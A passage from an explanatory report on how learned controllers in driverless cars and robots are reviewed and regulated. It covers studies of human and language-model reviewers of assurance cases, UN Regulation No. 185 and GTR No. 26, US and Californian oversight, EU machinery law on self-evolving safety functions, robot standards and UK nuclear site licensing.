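Reviewers also disagree about what makes a good objection. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed ratings of 172 defeaters, or objections, that GPT-4 wrote for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two people had separately scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it identified the flaw, the part of the case affected and the reason for concern.

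For the cruise control, the two reviewers gave the same score for the reason in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Both gave high scores so often that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 57%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here kappa was −0.02, and the highest value for any part of either case was 0.44. The reviewers were scoring machine-written objections, not deciding on a release, so these figures don't measure how often safety boards disagree. But they suggest that one reviewer's opinion is a weak reason to dismiss a defeater.

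### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do the four-step review. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four published assurance cases, which covered a lane management system, the Baidu Apollo driverless car software, an infusion pump and a messaging server. Each model did each step separately on each case, five times under each of three kinds of instruction, which produced 960 reviews.

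One of the researchers scored all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful they were. The instructions made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 with step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review, but 2.92 with only a basic description of the task. GPT-4o had the worst average, 3.59, also with the basic description.

The overall averages make the models' comments look more useful than they were, because the models were better at explaining their comments than at making useful ones. With its best instructions, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 1.2 for informativeness and 2.7 for usefulness, where lower is better. Its usefulness score was 3.0 in the last step, where it had to challenge the argument. The models also rated the assurance cases themselves, and in most comparisons their ratings agreed less than chance would predict.

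Some of the models' errors were basic. The infusion pump case used the label G3 for two different goals, one with evidence and one without. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence. All four models missed some unfinished claims and some duplicate labels, although a short conventional program could find every duplicate. They also criticised the cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers hadn't given the models. A company could easily avoid this by supplying the documents.

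Yu and colleagues had no complete list of the real faults in each case, so the scores don't show how many serious faults the models missed. The cases also had only 24 to 76 elements, far fewer than a full safety case for a car. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Yu and colleagues concluded that such models could help human reviewers but not replace them. A better test would be to plant known faults in a full-sized case and count how many a current model finds and how many false alarms it raises.

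Rohlinger and colleagues tried a narrower form of automation. They trained small classifiers on defeaters that the two human reviewers had scored alike, then tested them mostly on defeaters the reviewers had scored differently. They report that the classifiers had an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1 and agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other.

Both results are weaker than they sound. The 0.84 appears to count an answer as correct if it matches either reviewer. When compared with each reviewer separately, the classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top mark to 92% of the items, so a program that always gave the top mark would have done almost as well. The test set consisted mainly of defeaters on which the reviewers disagreed, so their level of agreement was easy to beat.

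### What frequent releases do to review

The more often a company retrains its controller, the more often it has to repeat the whole review. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who test driving systems, each from a different company, in six countries. Two said that shortages of time and equipment can reduce test coverage or force a team to accept known limitations. Two said they relied partly on experience when it was unclear how much testing was enough. Another described releasing software in stages, each with a mileage target. Nobody had a generally effective way to decide what "safe enough" means.

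This is direct evidence that schedules affect testing, but it comes from a small group, and seven of the nine interviews came from contacts the researchers already knew or had worked with. Song and colleagues don't report whether frequent approvals make reviewers less careful or less independent, and the concern that they do is based on reasoning.

Suppose a company releases a new version every two weeks, and one version in twenty has a serious fault. If reviewers catch 90% of the faulty versions, one gets through review about every eight years. If they are rushed and catch only 60%, one gets through about every two years.

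Small increases in risk can also add up across releases without any single review revealing the total. Suppose each release has a collision rate 5% higher than the last. Reviewers might accept every one, particularly if the car is still safer than human drivers, but after 14 releases the rate will have almost doubled. Road data would not reveal the individual increases, because distinguishing 2 collisions per million miles from 2.1 takes more than three billion miles with each version. Distinguishing 2 from 4 takes about 12 million miles with each. Reviewers should therefore compare each release with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one. Waymo's comparison with several earlier releases could do this if it goes back far enough.

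Reviewers may lose their independence in a similar way. A reviewer who works with the same developers for years comes to share their assumptions. A reviewer who suggests a fix for one release may have to judge it in the next. Each approval that turns out well makes the next one easier to give, even if the good result was luck.

To check whether its reviews are getting worse, a company could occasionally submit a version with a known fault, in simulation only, without telling the reviewers, and track whether they catch fewer of these versions over time. It could also rotate its reviewers and sometimes ask people who have never worked on the product to repeat a full review from the original evidence.

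## What regulators and outside assessors check, and when

Waymo and Zoox decide for themselves when a new software version is safe enough for their robotaxis. Whether a company needs outside approval depends on the kind of machine and the country. Driverless cars now have UN rules, which rely heavily on the safety case. Warehouse robots come under machinery law instead, and in the EU, whether they need an outside assessment may depend on a phrase that the law does not define.

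### Two UN instruments with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the same requirements for self-driving cars twice, because its members belong to two treaties with partly overlapping membership. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), only the 1958 agreement requires countries to recognise each other's approvals.

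No. 185 requires manufacturers to obtain type approval before selling a vehicle. A national approval authority, or a testing organisation it designates, assesses the design, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the result. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a rule on the competence of authorities also applied to the countries that receive an approval. The British delegate replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), an entry in a database of UN vehicle documents.

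According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start putting all or part of GTR No. 26 into national law, and to notify the forum in writing if it finds that it can't. The regulation does not create an approval system, and each country decides who does the assessing. A late amendment, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph because some of the countries have no such authority.

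The instruments also take effect differently. The forum established the GTR in June, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into law. No. 185 was still a draft under the treaty when the United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It will become law six months later, on 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, which was too early for No. 185.

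Type approval covers the vehicle, but a country can still control the service. Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds its own authorisation, operator licensing and in-use supervision. The UK government still has to write much of the detailed legislation. The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission issued *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* in 2022.

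### What an assessor examines before approval

The assessor starts with the manufacturer, which must run a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities it uses to find and control risks from development through service. Sidley describes periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external. An auditor can check whether the company has a procedure for change impact analysis and whether engineers follow it. This check doesn't show that a particular policy drives safely, but a company without such a procedure is unlikely to notice when its old evidence stops applying.

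The next check covers the test environments. The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that each gives believable results. The June amendment requires it to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. Imrie and colleagues' assumption that their simulator represents the delivery vehicle perfectly would need evidence at this stage. Draft guidance on the rules refers assessors to ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for competent and impartial laboratories, but GlobalAutoRegs (2026) notes that manufacturers and their contractors don't have to be accredited under it.

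The safety case then has to use claims, arguments and evidence to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk in its operating domain. The January draft also called for an independent review but did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, asked regulators to accept internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers. That is defensible under No. 185, where an authority also examines the case. In a country without prior approval, it could mean that no outsider reads the case before the cars go into service.

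Guidance on how much testing is enough remains loose. According to a European Commission proposal from April 2026, a manufacturer can judge its coverage by the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, but none of these is a robust measure alone. Another Commission proposal changed the explanation of "sufficient" tests of the fallback response, removing references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A third encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants in trials involving people. An assessor who wants confidence bounds on a failure rate may therefore have to ask for them.

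Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. They choose scenarios based on the system description and the claims in the safety case, and may test up to or beyond the edge of the operating domain. A handful of such tests is too few to measure a low failure rate, but developers can't tune a controller to them, just as they couldn't tune one to the verifiers' hidden missions for the delivery vehicle. The January draft of the GTR left such tests to each country's discretion.

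A collision during testing doesn't automatically end the application. SAE, an engineering standards body, has proposed that the guidance require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how it dealt with the cause in the final version.

Parts of the assessment process still need correcting. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom found requirements in No. 185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement, so two competent authorities could examine different things. A new series of workshops to resolve such problems of application began in October 2026, and in November the drafters submitted a guidance document covering both instruments.

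### Reports from cars in service

Approval brings a continuing duty to monitor the cars, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle must record safety data, protect it against tampering and make it retrievable in a standard format.

Manufacturers have to file periodic reports and reports on particular occurrences. The January draft's thresholds included an injury needing medical attention and damage that requires towing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and that a minor knock can disable a sensor and leave a modern car undrivable. The Alliance has an interest in fewer reports, but its complaint about towing is fair, because the threshold would make cars with fragile sensors look more dangerous than they are. Regulators still need reports of lesser events to notice a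 problem early, because serious injuries are so rare.

Assessors can use leading indicators, which track near misses and risky behaviour, instead of waiting for crashes. European Commission researchers tested several on a data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, it would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. That makes it useful for choosing which recordings to examine, but not for counting crashes, since most alarms would still be false.

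### When an update needs a new assessment

The UN's working papers treat retraining as a change to the product. One on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that regulated safety systems do not learn incrementally on the road. Retraining produces a new version. The manufacturer has to validate and verify that version again and submit it to a new assessment before delivering it under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates.

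This fits the evidence that retraining has unpredictable effects, but it would heavily burden a company that retrains every two weeks. The drafters list "system updates and thresholds" as future work, so they are still discussing which updates are minor and which need fresh approval.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different arrangement, in which manufacturers would run an audited AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, and authorities would not have to re-approve each model update. This would be faster, but a company with excellent procedures can still train a bad policy, as the delivery vehicle's developers did even though their candidate passed every internal check. The proposal would be much safer if the approved process included a full set of independent tests for every version, and if authorities could repeat some of those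 tests on randomly chosen versions.

The list also includes end-to-end driving models. Japan told the drafting group that these models' decisions are hard to inspect and their behaviour is hard to reproduce, so investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. It suggested identifying the specific problems before deciding whether the models need their own requirements. Until that is decided, assessors have to apply general rules to controllers with few intermediate outputs to check.

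The United Kingdom has also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers. The UK paper warns that responsibility might become unclear and that suppliers might withhold information. A driving policy's behaviour depends on the vehicle's brakes, sensors and size, so the paper still includes validation in the vehicle itself.

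### Are the driving requirements too modest?

The rules require a driving system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Its driving must not cause a collision, and it must detect and respond to relevant objects. The rules set no numerical limits on performance. In *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, the German trade magazine Autohaus called the demands on driving skill "überschaubar", or modest.

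American carmakers criticized the same passages for the opposite reasons. They argue that nobody can yet measure whether driving is competent and careful, and that a flat ban on causing collisions doesn't account for blocked sensors or the laws of physics. They would prefer the standard to be the absence of unreasonable risk. The two criticisms are compatible, because a requirement can be strict as written but weak in practice if an authority has no agreed way to tell who has failed it.

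The drafters deliberately placed more weight on safety management, the safety case and reports from service than on strict tests with pass marks. A fixed test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and once it is public, developers can train a controller to pass it. Fixed tests also tend to suit one kind of vehicle. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed rules that don't depend on the technology or its use.

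But fixed tests have an advantage over safety cases because every applicant faces the same ones. Judging a safety case takes expertise, and the carmakers' group claims that no jurisdiction can yet assess one in the depth the rules expect. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because a manufacturer could get approval from the least demanding authority and then sell the car in many other countries. A common set of simple driving tests would at least set a minimum standard for even the weakest assessment. It would work best alongside the safety case and unannounced scenarios.

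The FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the UN rules on automated driving systems, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) it called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### The United States reviews mostly after the fact

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, does not approve a driverless car before sale, and the carmakers' group argues that NHTSA has no legal power to run the kind of advance review the GTR describes. NHTSA can require crash reports, investigate defects and oversee recalls such as Zoox's. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations, though the text may still influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

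NHTSA is updating its guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and driverless deployment. Public comment runs until 31 July 2027. The guidance would remain voluntary.

A safety case also carries a legal risk in the United States that it does not carry in most other places. Lawyers for an injured person can demand internal documents, and a list of residual doubts would help them in court. The carmakers want protection from having such analyses used as admissions. Without any protection, companies have a reason to leave awkward defeaters out of the safety case, which would make it less useful to everyone. But if the protection were complete, an injured person might never learn that the company knew about the fault. A narrower rule could protect companies for recording a doubt but not for failing to deal with it.

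States can be stricter. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees companies that carry passengers in them. A larger operating domain can trigger a review, as with Waymo's January 2026 filing in California. Regulators can easily apply this trigger because a new district or type of road shows up on a map, but on its own it would miss a retrained policy that drives the same streets differently.

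### Learned safety functions under EU machinery law

In the EU, a robot that carries goods round a warehouse counts as machinery, and from 20 January 2027 it comes under the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. For most machinery, the manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles a technical file and declares that the product conforms, without an outside assessor. Annex I lists exceptions. Part A of the annex includes safety components and systems built into machines that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

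A manufacturer with a learned controller therefore has to ask two questions:

1. **Does the learned part ensure a safety function?** A safety function is one that reduces a risk, so that its failure could make the risk greater.
2. **Is its behaviour fully or partially self-evolving?** If both answers are yes, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

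The robot's design often determines whether an outside assessment is needed, because it determines whether a learned component ensures a safety function. Suppose a learned policy steers a warehouse robot, while a laser scanner and a conventional safety circuit stop it whenever someone comes too close. If the scanner and circuit provide all the necessary protection, the policy doesn't ensure a safety function, even if it steers badly. A trained camera system does ensure one if it has to recognise the person and trigger the stop, and so does an end-to-end policy that the manufacturer relies on to keep the robot clear of people. A verified monitor and fallback can therefore spare the manufacturer an outside assessment, as well as making the safety argument easier.

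When a product falls under Part A, the notified body can examine the design and leave the manufacturer to build matching copies, approve and audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, or verify a single machine. The manufacturer needs the notified body even if it follows a harmonised standard.

### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

Most makers would freeze the weights of a safety-related network before sale. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and there are good arguments on both sides about whether the term covers a network with frozen weights.

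The ordinary meaning of the words favours excluding frozen networks. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so it doesn't evolve. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after sale, which makes little sense for a model that can't change.

The rule's purpose supports the opposite reading. The regulation's recitals justify outside assessment by features such as dependence on data and opacity, both of which a frozen network has. If the category covered only machines that keep learning in service, it would cover very few products, because hardly any responsible manufacturer would let a safety function keep changing on a factory floor. On this view, training counts as the relevant evolution, even though it ends before the machine is sold.

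The narrow reading is closer to the wording, although the broad one better reflects the risk. Guidance from the European Commission can influence notified bodies and national authorities, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the narrow reading should at least record its reasons in the technical file and ask a notified body for its view before committing to a design. A manufacturer that releases a newly trained network every month has a weaker case for the narrow reading than one that never updates, because its machines do evolve, even if an engineer approves each update.

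Later changes can reopen the assessment. A manufacturer with a type-examination certificate has to tell the notified body about modifications that may affect conformity. Anyone else who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the original maker did not plan, that creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. For example, a warehouse owner who retrains a robot to drive faster, and then needs a new protective system to stop it in time, could legally become its manufacturer.

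The regulation also requires records that would help an investigator. Safety software must allow each version uploaded after sale to be logged for five years from its upload. Data on safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems must be kept for one year.

### AI requirements for machinery from 2028

The EU's AI Act originally treated AI that served as a safety component of a machine as high-risk if the machine needed outside assessment. The outcome of the argument about frozen networks therefore determined both whether a notified body had to be involved and whether the Act's separate requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness applied.

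In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, moved the AI requirements for machinery into machinery law. The Commission is to set them out in delegated acts (detailed rules it makes under powers in the main law), which are to apply from August 2028. Manufacturers should then have one set of rules and one assessment. For about a year and a half before that, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the added AI requirements, so a robot entering the market in 2027 may have to meet fewer specific requirements for its training data than the same model two years later.

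### Standards for industrial and humanoid robots

Laws of this kind set general aims, and standards supply much of the engineering detail. Standards are voluntary, but in the EU a product that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which received a major revision in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The revision added guidance on robots that work beside people, including limits on force and pressure when they touch someone. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, the closest match for a full-sized version of the delivery vehicle. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots.

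These standards mostly rely on conventional safety functions such as protective stops and speed limits. They suit a learned controller that works within such limits, but give an assessor little help when the network itself has to provide the protection. The methods in AMLAS are much more helpful in that case.

The usual safe response to a fault is to cut the power. This stops a robot arm bolted to the floor, but it makes a two-legged humanoid fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A humanoid's balance controller, which is often learned, therefore has to keep working during an emergency. Assessors can learn little about this danger from evidence that a humanoid meets the standard for fixed arms. ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance.

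### Robots on nuclear sites

British nuclear sites have the longest experience of continuing review. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which published a report on AI safety in 2026, licenses each site's operator. The operator writes the safety case, and the regulator's inspectors examine selected parts of it, looking more closely where the danger is greater.

The licence also requires an operator to classify each modification by how much harm it could do if it were badly conceived or carried out. The most significant modifications may need the regulator's agreement. The review of a new policy would therefore depend on the worst thing the robot could do. For a robot that measures radiation, the review could be fairly light if a conventional wrapper prevented the robot from approaching anything dangerous. The same retraining could need much more evidence if the robot handled nuclear material.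 The operator also has to review the whole safety case periodically, typically every ten years.

The periodic review can catch what triggers based on modifications miss, such as surroundings that have drifted while the software stayed the same.

| Regime | Evidence required | Reviewer | Trigger for a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, due in force on 30 January 2027 | Audited safety management, credible tests, safety case, reports from service | National approval authority or the testing organisation it designates | A retrained version; thresholds for smaller updates remain under discussion |
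| GTR No. 26, established in June 2026 | The same, once a country adopts it | Whoever national law appoints | Set by national law |
| US federal rules for driverless cars | Manufacturer's own certification and crash reports; a safety case is voluntary | Manufacturer first, NHTSA afterwards | A suspected defect or a reported crash |
| California's rules for robotaxis | Permit applications and safety plans | Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission | An expanded operating domain, among other changes |
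| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Vehicle approval, plus authorisation and operator licensing | Government authorities | Detailed legislation still to come |
| EU machinery with conventional safety functions, from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment and technical file | Usually the manufacturer | A substantial modification |
| EU machinery with self-evolving safety functions, from 20 January 2027 | The same, plus an outside conformity assessment; further AI requirements from August 2028 | Notified body | A change that may affect conformity, or a substantial modification |
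| UK nuclear site licence | Safety case for the site and its modifications | Site operator, with the Office for Nuclear Regulation examining selected parts | A modification, or the periodic review |
| ISO robot standards | Risk assessment and tests of safety functions | Manufacturer or installer, or a certifier they hire | A change to the robot or its application |
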